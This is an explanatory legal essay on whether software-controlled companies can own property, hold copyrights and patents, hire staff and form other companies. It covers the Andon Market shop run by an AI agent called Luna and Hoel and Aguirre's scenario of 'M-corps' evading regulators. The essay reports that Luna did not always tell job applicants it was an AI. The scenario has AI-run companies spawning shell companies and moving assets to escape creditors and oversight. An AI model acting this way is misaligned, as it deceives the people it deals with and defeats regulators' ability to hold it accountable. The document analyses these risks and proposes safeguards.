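Suppose a thief uses a copied key to take 12 bitcoin from an algorithm-controlled company, then keeps four and sells eight to an innocent buyer. The company can sue the thief for the four coins and the proceeds of the other eight, and it can ask a court to freeze any coins that have reached an exchange. It probably cannot recover the eight from the buyer. A program that held the coins without a company would have no claim against anybody, though its founder might have one if the founder still owned the coins.

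A company can also be the innocent buyer, because the Code defines a purchaser as a person and its definition of a person includes companies. A program without a company can receive coins but cannot get the protection Article 12 gives a purchaser.

The company's creditors can also claim the money it owns. A court can order a bank to pay them from the company's account, but if the money is in bitcoin, there may be nobody to order except the company itself, whose software has the key. Bayern suggests that courts could enforce a judgment by breaking into the system and seizing the key. They would first have to find the system, and software can hide its location fairly well.

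### Copyright in what the software produces

A company can easily own copyright in work made by humans. It can buy the copyright, which requires a document signed by the current owner, or it can employ the creator. Under the Copyright Act's "work made for hire" rule, an employer is treated as the author of what its employees produce for their jobs. Freelance work qualifies only in certain categories and with a written agreement, so a company that commissions a freelance illustrator usually needs the illustrator to sign over the copyright.

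A company that might last for centuries has a reason to employ people to create works rather than buy copyrights from them. Authors who sign over a copyright can generally take it back after 35 years, and so can their heirs. Neither can take back the copyright in work made for hire, which the company keeps for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

Different rules apply to work that the software produces. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Writing for the court, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to be the author "in the first instance".

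The Act never defines "author", so the court inferred the meaning from its other provisions. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. The provisions that mention computer programs treat them as tools that have owners. Millett concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. She did not say that every author must have each of these attributes, since many authors have no children.

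Thaler replied that a corporation has no lifespan or children either, yet the law accepts corporations as authors. Millett answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author". A human being creates the work, and the law immediately passes the author's rights to the employer. If no human created the work, there are no rights to pass on. This also defeated Thaler's argument that the Creativity Machine was his employee.

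Contract law can bind an algorithm-controlled company as the user of its software, even with no human involved. But being the user does not help the company in copyright, because Millett wrote that the person who created, operated or used the AI must be human.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It gave no reasons, and declining to hear a case does not mean it agrees with the lower court's decision. The appeals court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, in which case Congress could not change the rule. It also did not rule on Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had raised it too late.

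Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, because a business can name whoever used the AI as the author. That is plausible for a film studio with human staff, but a company with no staff has nobody to name, except perhaps a founder who wrote the original program and left years ago.

The founder's claim looks weak under the government's current view. Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with an image he made with the AI system Midjourney, and he is suing over the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the image Midjourney produced is not copyrightable, even though Allen selected it and then revised it in Photoshop. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art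 Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen, who worked at length on one picture, is not the author of what Midjourney produced, a founder who once told a program to run a profitable business is very unlikely to be the author of everything it later writes.

Suppose the pump company's software writes a 200-page repair manual, and a competitor copies it word for word. The company probably cannot stop the copying, because a manual with no human author may have no copyright. The company could instead keep the manual secret and rely on trade-secret law, which does not require a human author, but a secret manual is not much use to customers. It could make customers promise not to copy the manual, but that would not bind a competitor who had made no such promise. Trademark law would stop the competitor from using the company's name. The company could also pay an illustrator to draw new diagrams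 and own the copyright in those.

### Patents and human inventors

Similarly, a company can own patents on what people invent. If it employs a chemist who invents a new coating for the pumps, the chemist can assign the patent rights to the company, and the company can apply for the patent itself. But the application has to name the chemist as the inventor.

In another of Thaler's cases, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal court that hears patent appeals held that only natural persons can be inventors. The US Patent and Trademark Office applies that decision in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), telling examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. A company cannot avoid this by filing abroad first, because the Office will not accept a claim to the filing date of a foreign application that names an AI as the only inventor.

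To be an inventor, a person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working thing. Under the guidance, "a general goal or research plan" is not enough, and someone who tells the software to find a better coating has only a goal. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and says a tool may "generate ideas" for the human inventor who uses it. It does not settle how much the human must add when the software produces the whole formula.

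If the company named its bookkeeper as the inventor, the application could succeed, because the Office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. But a court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor, and a competitor accused of infringement could ask the bookkeeper under oath how the coating works. Secrecy is safer for an invention that only software conceived, provided that competitors cannot work out the formula by analysing the coating.

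### When the company owns the software that controls it

Step 3 of Bayern's method makes the LLC the owner of its controlling software and computers, so no outside owner can switch the software off or sell it. The arrangement is oddly circular, because the program decides what the company does with its property, including the program itself.

Property law doesn't seem to forbid a company from owning the program that controls it. The Copyright Act assumes that every program has an owner, and here that owner is the company. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined another form of self-ownership, in which a corporation bought back all its own shares and so had no owner left. Häusermann thinks that a Swiss foundation could own an autonomous system and exist to carry out the system's activities, but Swiss law would require the foundation's highest governing body to include at least one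 human being.

The company's rights in its software depend on how the founder built it. If a person wrote the program, it has a copyright that the founder can assign to the company. If the software later rewrites itself, the new code may have no copyright, so the protected share of the program may shrink with each revision. Copyright also may not protect model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, because an automated process produces them. The company can own the computers that store the weights and can treat the weights as a trade secret. But if a leak makes the weights public, the company may be unable to stop strangers from running them.

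Many companies will not fully own the system that controls them, because it depends on a rented model. The company has a contract with an AI developer and owns neither the weights nor the computers that run them. Subject to that contract, the developer can raise the price, replace the model with a new version or end the service. The developer is an outsider, but this gives it more practical power over the company than a powerless member has.

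A company that owns everything faces a different danger, because creditors can take its controlling software like any other asset. Suppose the company loses a lawsuit and owes $90,000, so a court officer seizes its server and sells it at auction. The company still exists, and its operating agreement still requires it to follow the program. If the agreement identifies the program only as whatever runs on that server, the buyer could edit the program and control the company's decisions. A careful founder would keep a spare copy elsewhere and have the agreement either identify the program by a digital fingerprint of its code or require a secret key to authenticate its instructions.

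## Can it hire people and give them orders?

An algorithm-controlled company can hire people, because a job is a contract between a worker and an employer, and the employer can be a company. A barista at a coffee chain has a contract with the chain, not with its chief executive, and keeps the job when the chief executive leaves. In every American state except Montana, employment is normally "at will", so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The employer does not generally have to show that a human made the decision to fire someone.

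### Employees and contractors

A company can hire employees or independent contractors. The main difference is that the company controls, or has the right to control, how an employee does the work (*Restatement (Third) of Agency*). A painter who quotes $3,000 for a shopfront, brings the brushes and chooses the hours is a contractor, while an assistant who works the shifts the shop sets is an employee.

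Employees cost more to hire properly than contractors, who get the agreed price. Employees are usually entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and insurance against injury and unemployment, and the company must deduct tax from their pay. The company cannot avoid these obligations just by calling an employee a contractor, because courts look at how the two sides actually deal with each other. California is especially strict. It treats workers as employees, with many exceptions, unless the business proves that they are free from its control, do work outside its usual business and have their own independent trade.

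Software can easily control contractors so closely that the law treats them as employees. A program that tracks couriers by GPS and tells them which street to take exercises a lot of control over them, and a court would probably treat that control as the company's. If the company had classified 100 such couriers as contractors, it could owe all of them back pay.

### Whose orders an employee has to follow

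Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, so they must not take bribes from its suppliers or secretly compete with it. They also owe a duty of obedience, which under the Restatement means following lawful instructions from "the principal and persons designated by the principal". Software is not a person, so a company cannot designate it as a supervisor in this sense. But it doesn't need to, because under Bayern's operating agreement the company has adopted the software's output as its own instruction. If the software sends a shop assistant a message to open at nine, the instruction legally comes from the company, and the assistant has a duty to follow it.

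Employees owe these duties to the company, not to anyone behind it. Suppose the founder, who left years ago, phones the assistant and asks for $2,000 of stock as a favour. The assistant must refuse both that request and any instruction from the founder to ignore the software. A program without a company could still pay people to do things, but they would owe it no loyalty or obedience.

The duty of obedience has limits. Employees can refuse unlawful orders, and they can resign, since American courts do not force people to work. They also have to interpret instructions sensibly. If the software tells the assistant to sell $40 candles for 40 cents, the assistant has good reason to think the price is a mistake and should report it before selling any, although in a company with no human managers the report goes to the software that made the mistake.

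Federal law protects most private-sector employees who join a union but not supervisors, whom it defines as individuals who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A human "store manager" who only passes on the software's decisions does not use such judgement, so the law probably protects them. If the staff form a union, the company must bargain with it in good faith, and can hire a human negotiator to do so.

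### Andon Market

The best-documented case of software hiring and managing people is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, announced it in a blog post on 9 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. Luna also had email, a phone line and a view of the shop through security cameras.

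Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and decor. It needed people for the physical work and started with contractors. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up shelves.

An AI in charge of a San Francisco shop hired two full-time employees to run it. The AI advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone for 5 to 15 minutes, and offered some of them work after a single call. It turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It said this was because mentioning it in the advertisement would "confuse candidates" and put good ones off. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that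 the staff greet customers and restock shelves.

Legally, however, the staff work for Andon Labs, not for Luna or a company that Luna controls. Andon Labs guarantees their pay and promised in its launch post that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but it added "For now" and predicted that such guarantees would eventually become impossible to keep.

Andon Labs also kept the power to step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical, and Luna could ask it for help. *On Running a Real Business*, a post attributed to Luna, describes the arrangement 13 days after opening. According to the post, Luna had ordered tinned seafood and changed staff schedules without prior human approval, but had reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board". The post is weak evidence of how much the humans did, because it is the agent's own account of its independence, written in reply to sceptics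 on an internet forum.

In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Under the staff handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna kept forgiving the lateness because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search for the policy and consider whether the employee was right for the job.

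In law, a company with human managers dismissed its own employee on advice it had prompted a program to give. News reports described this as the first time an AI had fired a human. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other AI models and reported that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more.

The shop had made sales but no profit by August. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale, and it had tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local news site's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. That is a reason to distrust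 the company's larger claims, but real people did apply for the jobs and take instructions from the software. The model behind Luna has also changed since the summer. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026, shows Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the models named in August news reports.

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way, with an agent called Mona. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made offers. He also said that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The baristas have had to correct some of Mona's decisions. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes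 Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

### Where employment law expects a human

Because Andon Labs was the employer, neither experiment shows how an algorithm-controlled company would handle the paperwork. Several steps under American law call for a human being, and the company can hire someone to do most of them.

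| What the law requires | Can an employee do it? | Can an outside firm do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name a "responsible party" to the tax authority | Only an employee who really controls the company or its money | No, though a firm can submit the form |
| Check a new worker's right to work | Yes, but not their own | Yes |
| Run payroll | Yes | Yes |
| Take charge of safety | Yes, with real authority to fix hazards | Often, on the same condition |

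The tax authority's requirement is the hardest to meet. A company that pays wages needs an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and its application must name a responsible party, a human being with enough control over the company or its assets to direct what happens to them. The IRS does not accept a nominee, so a bookkeeper who signs forms but decides nothing does not qualify. A founder can truthfully apply before leaving, but the company must report a new responsible party within 60 days of a change. If software now controls everything, the company may have no one it can truthfully name. It would still have its number and could go on paying people, but it would be breaking the reporting rule.

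The right-to-work check is easier. Within three business days of a new employee's start, someone has to examine documents such as a passport and sign Form I-9 under penalty of perjury. The company can appoint almost anyone to do this, including a notary or a specialist firm, though it remains responsible for their mistakes. Since workers can't check their own documents, an outsider has to check the first employee's, but that employee can then check the second's.

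Payroll firms routinely calculate wages, deduct tax and file returns for other companies. Having a human in charge matters more if the company runs out of money. Federal law can make the people who control a company's payments personally liable if they deliberately fail to hand over the tax deducted from wages. Managers with enough control over staff can also be liable for unpaid wages. A clerk who only carries out the software's payment instructions would probably not be liable under either rule. If the company collapsed owing its staff $30,000, they might be able to claim only from the company, although bankruptcy law would put much of their recent pay ahead of ordinary suppliers' bills.

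The employer, which can be a company, has a general duty to provide a safe workplace. But some safety rules call for a particular person. California employers need a written safety programme that identifies who has the authority and responsibility to carry it out. On construction sites, federal rules require a "competent person" to inspect trenches every day, and this person must have authority to correct hazards promptly. Someone who has to wait for the software's permission before ordering workers out of a trench does not qualify. The company therefore has to give a human at least some real power over its operations.

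A company could avoid much of this by using a staffing agency, which employs the workers, checks their documents, pays them and assigns them to customers. Andon Labs does roughly this for Luna. The agency would want to know who its customer was and would probably ask for payment in advance. The company could still share liability as a joint employer if its software directed the workers closely, and it would usually need a tax number for its own returns.

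American law has no general rule that a human must decide whom to hire or fire. The European Union comes closer with a 2024 directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement. It requires a human to make any decision to dismiss someone who works through a digital platform, such as a food-delivery app.

### When software turns applicants away

Federal law forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, sex, religion or disability. A separate statute protects workers aged 40 and over at employers with at least 20 employees. Some states cover smaller businesses, and California's main statute generally applies to employers with at least five.

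Applicants can prove discrimination by showing that the employer meant to treat them worse, which raises the problem of what a company without people can intend. They can also prove it without showing intent, through "disparate impact", meaning that a neutral-looking practice excludes one group far more than another and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job.

Suppose the software invites 60 of 100 white applicants to interview but only 30 of 100 Black applicants. The second rate is half the first, and a long-standing rule of thumb treats anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. Even if no human chose the result, the company has to show that whatever the software selected for is related to the job. That would be easy for Luna's preference for retail experience, but hard if the software ranked people by a pattern that nobody can explain. In 2025 President Trump ordered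 federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue.

*Mobley v. Workday* will help to determine who else can be liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, filed the case in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday was not the employer for those jobs, but in 2024 the court let him argue that it was the employers' agent, because they had given it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

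*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. At a hearing that month, Workday, a California company, argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead. These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether the software discriminated.

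An algorithm-controlled company that hires its own staff is the employer, so it can be liable without anyone having to show that it acted as an employer's agent, as they would with Workday. The Workday case matters more if the company rents its screening software, because rejected applicants might then be able to sue the vendor as well. That would help them if the company had no money.

Some states also require employers to disclose their use of AI. Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring decisions since January 2026, so Luna's practice of waiting for applicants to ask before disclosing it would be risky there.

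### People who can sign, inspect, carry and appear

Hiring gives a company more power in the physical world than any of its other capacities. A company can buy a warehouse, but someone has to unlock the door, sign for deliveries and notice that the roof leaks. A human being also has to see a notary before the company can sell the building. The company can hire people to do all this, including a lawyer, but it is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work.

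According to LoPucki, an algorithm could act offline by hiring people and giving them orders. These agents and employees could open the company's bank accounts, conduct interviews, meet customers and appear in court. An algorithm-controlled company might then be "virtually indistinguishable" from an ordinary one.

Where the law requires a human director, LoPucki expects the company to hire an obedient one. Professional "nominee directors" sell this service, and the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Their contracts commonly require them to follow instructions and resign when asked. Almost everywhere, the law requires directors to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but LoPucki argues that in practice they will obey a shareholder who can replace them at any moment. Some countries require a human mainly so that someone can be held responsible. In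 an Indian limited liability partnership, for example, the designated partners can have purely clerical duties and still be liable for penalties if the partnership breaks the statute's rules.

Andon Market supports the first part of this account. Contractors painted the shop and built its shelves on instructions from software, and other people accepted jobs there after one phone call. The contractors are the better evidence, because a painter mostly needs to know that payment will arrive. The employees had a guarantee from a company with human founders, so their willingness to work there doesn't show that people would take a permanent job without such a guarantee.

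The experiment gives less support to the idea that software would control people by threatening to replace them. LoPucki expected such companies to be ruthless, but Luna let an employee arrive late for weeks, and Petersson said a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. If software does not retain its own rules, its threats to enforce them also won't be credible. Its leniency could change, as Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals".

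LoPucki's account also pays little attention to how much authority the hired people need. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs at Andon Market. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone, and Luna was offline. An employee was in the shop but couldn't accept cash or a card, because nobody had authorised the staff to take payments. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before the mugs arrived, broken. The employee could have completed the sale in a minute if the company had let staff make sales.

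## Can it own and run other companies?

The law allows a company to fill some roles with another company instead of a human being. One company can own a second, manage it and sign contracts for it, and the second can do the same for a third. Software that controls one company can therefore set up more without finding a new human founder each time.

### How companies came to own companies

For most of the nineteenth century, an American corporation generally could not buy shares in another unless a statute or its own charter allowed it. Businessmen who wanted to combine several companies had to have individuals, rather than a parent company, hold the shares. In 1882 the shareholders of about forty oil companies transferred their shares to nine trustees, including John D. Rockefeller, who ran the companies together as the Standard Oil Trust.

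In a series of statutes that began in 1888, New Jersey allowed corporations to own shares in other corporations, and in 1899 a New Jersey corporation took over the shares of the Standard Oil group. Other states followed, partly because states compete for the fees and taxes that companies pay where they incorporate. A corporation could now head a business group in place of a set of named people.

Section 123 of Delaware's corporation code lets a corporation buy, hold, pledge, sell and vote shares or other interests in any company. Section 3.02 of the Model Business Corporation Act gives a similar power and also lets a corporation be a partner, member or manager of another entity. In Delaware, a company can also be a member or manager of an LLC, or the general partner of a limited partnership. A general partner runs the partnership's business and is liable for its debts.

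The main exception is that a company generally cannot sit on a corporation's board. But the Model Act lets the shareholders of a private corporation abolish the board by unanimous agreement, as Bayern points out in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021). A parent company that holds all the shares could probably do this alone.

These rules give software a way around Delaware's definition of a manager. An LLC cannot name a program as its manager, but it can name a second LLC whose operating agreement requires it to follow the program. Only the second LLC depends on Bayern's argument that such an agreement is valid, since the first LLC's manager is an ordinary legal person.

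### Personhood "like fire"

A program that controls one company could have it form another and put a different program in charge. In Delaware, this takes a short certificate, a fee and a registered agent, which is a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. No official asks whether the founder is human. Bayern, quoted by LoPucki, has written that legal personhood is "like fire" because anyone who has it can grant it. Bayern also calls operating agreements "viral" because an agreement that directs one company can cause it to enter into more agreements.

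The comparison with fire is accurate for legal capacity but not for money. If a company with $10,000 puts $4,000 into a subsidiary, the subsidiary can own property and sue just as its parent can, but the two still have only $10,000 between them. Delaware also charged each LLC an annual tax of $300 in 2025, so a thousand of them would have cost $300,000 that year, before paying registered agents.

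### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's cross-ownership technique uses the same power to deal with the contested last step of his method, in which the founder leaves an LLC with no members. It works like this:

1. The founder forms two companies, North LLC and South LLC, and is the only member of each.
2. The founder gives each company an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program.
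3. North becomes a member of South, and South becomes a member of North.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

A Delaware LLC with no members generally has to dissolve unless a new one joins within 90 days, or within another period set by its agreement. North and South avoid this because each always has one member. A single LLC could not avoid it by owning itself, because Delaware law normally cancels any interest an LLC acquires in itself. If two corporations owned each other, nobody could elect either board, because a Delaware corporation's shares carry no votes while a subsidiary it controls holds them. The LLC statute has no such rule.

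A judge might still decide that North and South are really one company with no members, which would bring back the original question. Debt is a more practical danger. If North goes bankrupt, a trustee takes charge of its property, including its membership of South. Some courts have let a trustee use all the powers of an LLC's only member. Unless South's agreement removed those powers, the trustee could rewrite the agreement and switch off the program. Delaware's draft bill for companies with AI managers would bar any such company from being a member of another, so they could not own each other.

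### A chain of three companies

Chains of ownership are far more common than circular ownership. Suppose a program controls Top LLC, which has $500,000. Top forms Middle LLC and invests $120,000 in it. Middle then forms Bottom LLC and invests $100,000 in it, and Bottom starts delivering water pumps by van.

| Company | Who owns it | Who decides for it | Cash it keeps | Who owes its debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
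| Top | Its members, if it has any | The program, under Top's operating agreement | $380,000 | Top |
| Middle | Top | Top, as manager | $20,000 | Middle |
| Bottom | Middle | Middle, as manager | $100,000 | Bottom |

If the program outputs an instruction to lease a second van for Bottom, Top's operating agreement makes that instruction Top's decision. Top then decides for Middle, and Middle decides for Bottom. Only Top's agreement has to mention software. A leasing company that asks for Bottom's documents will correctly learn that Middle manages it, which is an ordinary arrangement.

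If Bottom's van hits a cyclist and a court awards the cyclist $400,000, the cyclist can collect Bottom's $100,000 but normally has no claim to the $400,000 that Top and Middle still hold. Blycha and colleagues write that responsibility for what corporations do "ultimately remains tethered to identifiable humans". In most corporate groups, an investigator who follows the chain upwards will eventually find people, but if Top has no members or human managers, the investigator will find only an operating agreement and a program.

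### When a parent has to pay

The leading American case on parent companies is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International, which later changed its name to Bestfoods, to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. The Supreme Court held unanimously that owning and controlling a subsidiary does not make a parent liable for the subsidiary's pollution. The parent has to pay only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself operated the plant.

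Several people had held office in both companies, so the Court had to explain which company their acts should be attributed to. It said courts should presume that what such people do for the subsidiary counts as the subsidiary's act, not the parent's. But one CPC manager who held no post at the subsidiary had played a large part in the plant's environmental affairs. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether his role made CPC an operator of the plant.

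A program that runs both companies holds no office in either, so the presumption may not protect Top. Suppose Bottom also stores solvents, and the program tells Bottom's staff to bury the waste. If Top owns the program and the computers, a court could find that Top's own equipment directed the disposal, which would put the program in a similar position to the manager who acted only for the parent. The founder could reduce this risk by giving Bottom its own copy of the program and an operating agreement that adopts the copy's output. The *Bestfoods* test therefore seems to make liability for a polluted site depend on how many copies of a program exist, which would be an odd result.

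The pollution statute has its own definition of an operator, but ordinary negligence law also makes a company liable for its own wrongs. If Top's program set Bottom a delivery schedule that no driver could meet safely, the cyclist could sue Top directly for negligence, without piercing the corporate veil.

### Piercing the veil when one program runs both companies

State law governs most veil-piercing, and the tests vary. Courts usually look for an owner who dominated the company so completely that it had no separate existence, and who used that control for a fraud or a similar injustice. Typical evidence includes mixed bank accounts, missing records and an owner who drained the company's cash. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them, though the study did not include disputes that settled.

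It should be easy to show that a single program dominates both companies, but courts require more than control, because every parent controls its wholly owned subsidiaries. Software can also keep up the formalities better than most people do. At almost no cost, it can keep separate accounts for each company, write a contract for every loan between them and record the reasons for each decision. But perfect paperwork that a program generates automatically is much weaker evidence that the companies are separate than sloppy paperwork is that the owner never respected their separation.

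Courts that insist on fraudulent intent would have to decide whose intent counts. Many courts require less, such as an owner's failure to give the company enough money for the risks of its business, which a judge can establish from bank statements. If the cyclist pierced the veil at both levels, Top and Middle could easily cover the missing $300,000, and the cyclist would not need to find a human being. The lack of people matters if the whole group is short of money, because the cyclist then has nobody above Top to sue.

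A program could also split one business among several sister companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was injured by a New York taxi whose corporate owner had two cabs and only the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The pedestrian sued William Carlton, allegedly a shareholder in ten such corporations. New York's highest court rejected the claim against Carlton personally, as the pedestrian had presented it, but distinguished it from a claim that the corporations were all parts of one larger business, which could then be made to pay. The second kind of claim is well suited to use against a software-run group because it does not depend on finding a human owner. It is not available everywhere, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected a version of it in 2008.

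Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), would add up liability across all AI entities under common control. Zucca argues that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many with very little money in each. If Top had split its $500,000 equally among fifty companies, the cyclist could have collected only $10,000. Many of these entities may also run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause accidents in all of them at once. Zucca would therefore make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability.

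### Thousands of machine corporations

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) imagine what software might do with these powers on a much larger scale. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of their paper argues that current AI systems do not qualify for the rights of natural persons, but they then warn that corporate rights could give AI systems many of the same powers. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) calls this route "a massive shortcut", since an AI that runs a company would inherit whatever rights companies have won.

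Hoel and Aguirre call a company without humans a machine corporation, or "M-corp". *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps do business in the United States or the European Union but register in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country that already permits organisations governed through blockchain software. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

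The authors argue that an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a human competitor also has to worry about prison. Suppose a scheme would earn $1 million and has a 20% chance of a $6 million fine. The expected fine is $1.2 million, so the scheme would lose money on average. But if the M-corp keeps only $50,000 in the company that runs the scheme and moves the profits out as they arrive, the expected loss may be as little as $10,000. *Human Indignity* (2018) described a simpler version, a "suicidal corporation" that another company forms to achieve some legal or illegal goal and that then ceases to exist.

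Parts of the scenario are legal now, and human owners already use them. A company can form any number of subsidiaries, register them abroad, have each one sue, and sell property between them at a fair price. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but those bans would probably not apply to an M-corp, because it is legally a company.

The scenario also assumes that software can run thousands of businesses without people, and that banks or payment services will keep accepting new companies with no human controller. American banks are supposed to identify such a person, though cryptocurrency would avoid the problem. Another assumption is that regulators can deal with only one company at a time, but a federal injunction also binds anyone who has notice of it and acts together with the defendant, which could include sister companies. A court can appoint a receiver to seize and manage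 a group's assets, and states can dissolve the corporations they create, as *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes.

### Getting the money back

Every state has a law against moving assets out of a creditor's reach. Most have adopted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or its predecessor, which let creditors undo two kinds of transfer. The first is a transfer the debtor made with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Courts infer intent from warning signs, such as a recent lawsuit against the debtor or a transfer to an affiliate.

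The other kind requires no intent. A creditor can usually undo a transfer if the debtor did not receive reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or became insolvent as a result. This rule works as well against software as against people, because nobody has to work out what the program was trying to do. Suppose Bottom sends $90,000 to a sister company, Side LLC, for nothing on the day after the accident. The cyclist can ask a court to make Side repay it. If Side has passed the money to a fourth company, the cyclist can pursue that company too, unless it gave value in good faith. Creditors generally have four years to bring such a claim.

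A transfer to Bottom's own new subsidiary would be harder to undo, because Bottom would receive an interest in the subsidiary worth roughly what it had transferred. The cyclist would have to try to collect from that interest instead. If a new company took over Bottom's van, staff and customers, a court might treat it as a continuation of Bottom and make it pay Bottom's debts.

These rules cover much of the scenario in principle, but enforcing them is slow. Software could move $90,000 through ten companies in a few minutes, and the cyclist's lawyer might need months to get each company's records. A court order against Side is useful if Side has an American bank account, but it may be worthless if Side is a Marshall Islands company whose only asset is bitcoin and whose program holds the key. Fraudulent-transfer law therefore protects creditors best when they can get a court to freeze the money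 early, and a regulator can more easily afford to seek a freeze than an injured cyclist can.

### A human being in control of each company

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company that forms or operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. According to Markovic, they also propose:

- a national registry that gives each AI agent an ID, like a licence plate, and links it to a human supervisor;
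- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, with more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm;
- new international anti-money-laundering standards that could cut M-corps off from banks.

They also recommend building AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which addresses their separate concern about natural personhood.

Arbel and colleagues would require less oversight, since the human owners of an A-corp need not supervise it continuously. They rely instead on the owners' incentives. An owner who has invested $200,000 has a reason to choose reliable software, but one who has invested $500 has much less reason, so the A-corp needs rules about capital more than Hoel and Aguirre's version does. With Hoel and Aguirre's, however, if the software makes 5,000 decisions a day, the responsible human must either slow it down or approve most of them unread.

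Both approaches depend on tracing a chain of companies to a person. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes an identity system that would keep an entity dormant unless its chain of control, whether made up of shell companies or machines, led to a human or an accountable fiduciary. Bayern, who is generally relaxed about software-run companies, has also suggested that public records might track companies' human representatives more directly.

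Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to make most small companies report the people who own or control them, but the Treasury has since rolled back the requirement. Nearly two dozen states have sued to stop the rollback, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*, arguing that it illegally repeals a law Congress enacted.

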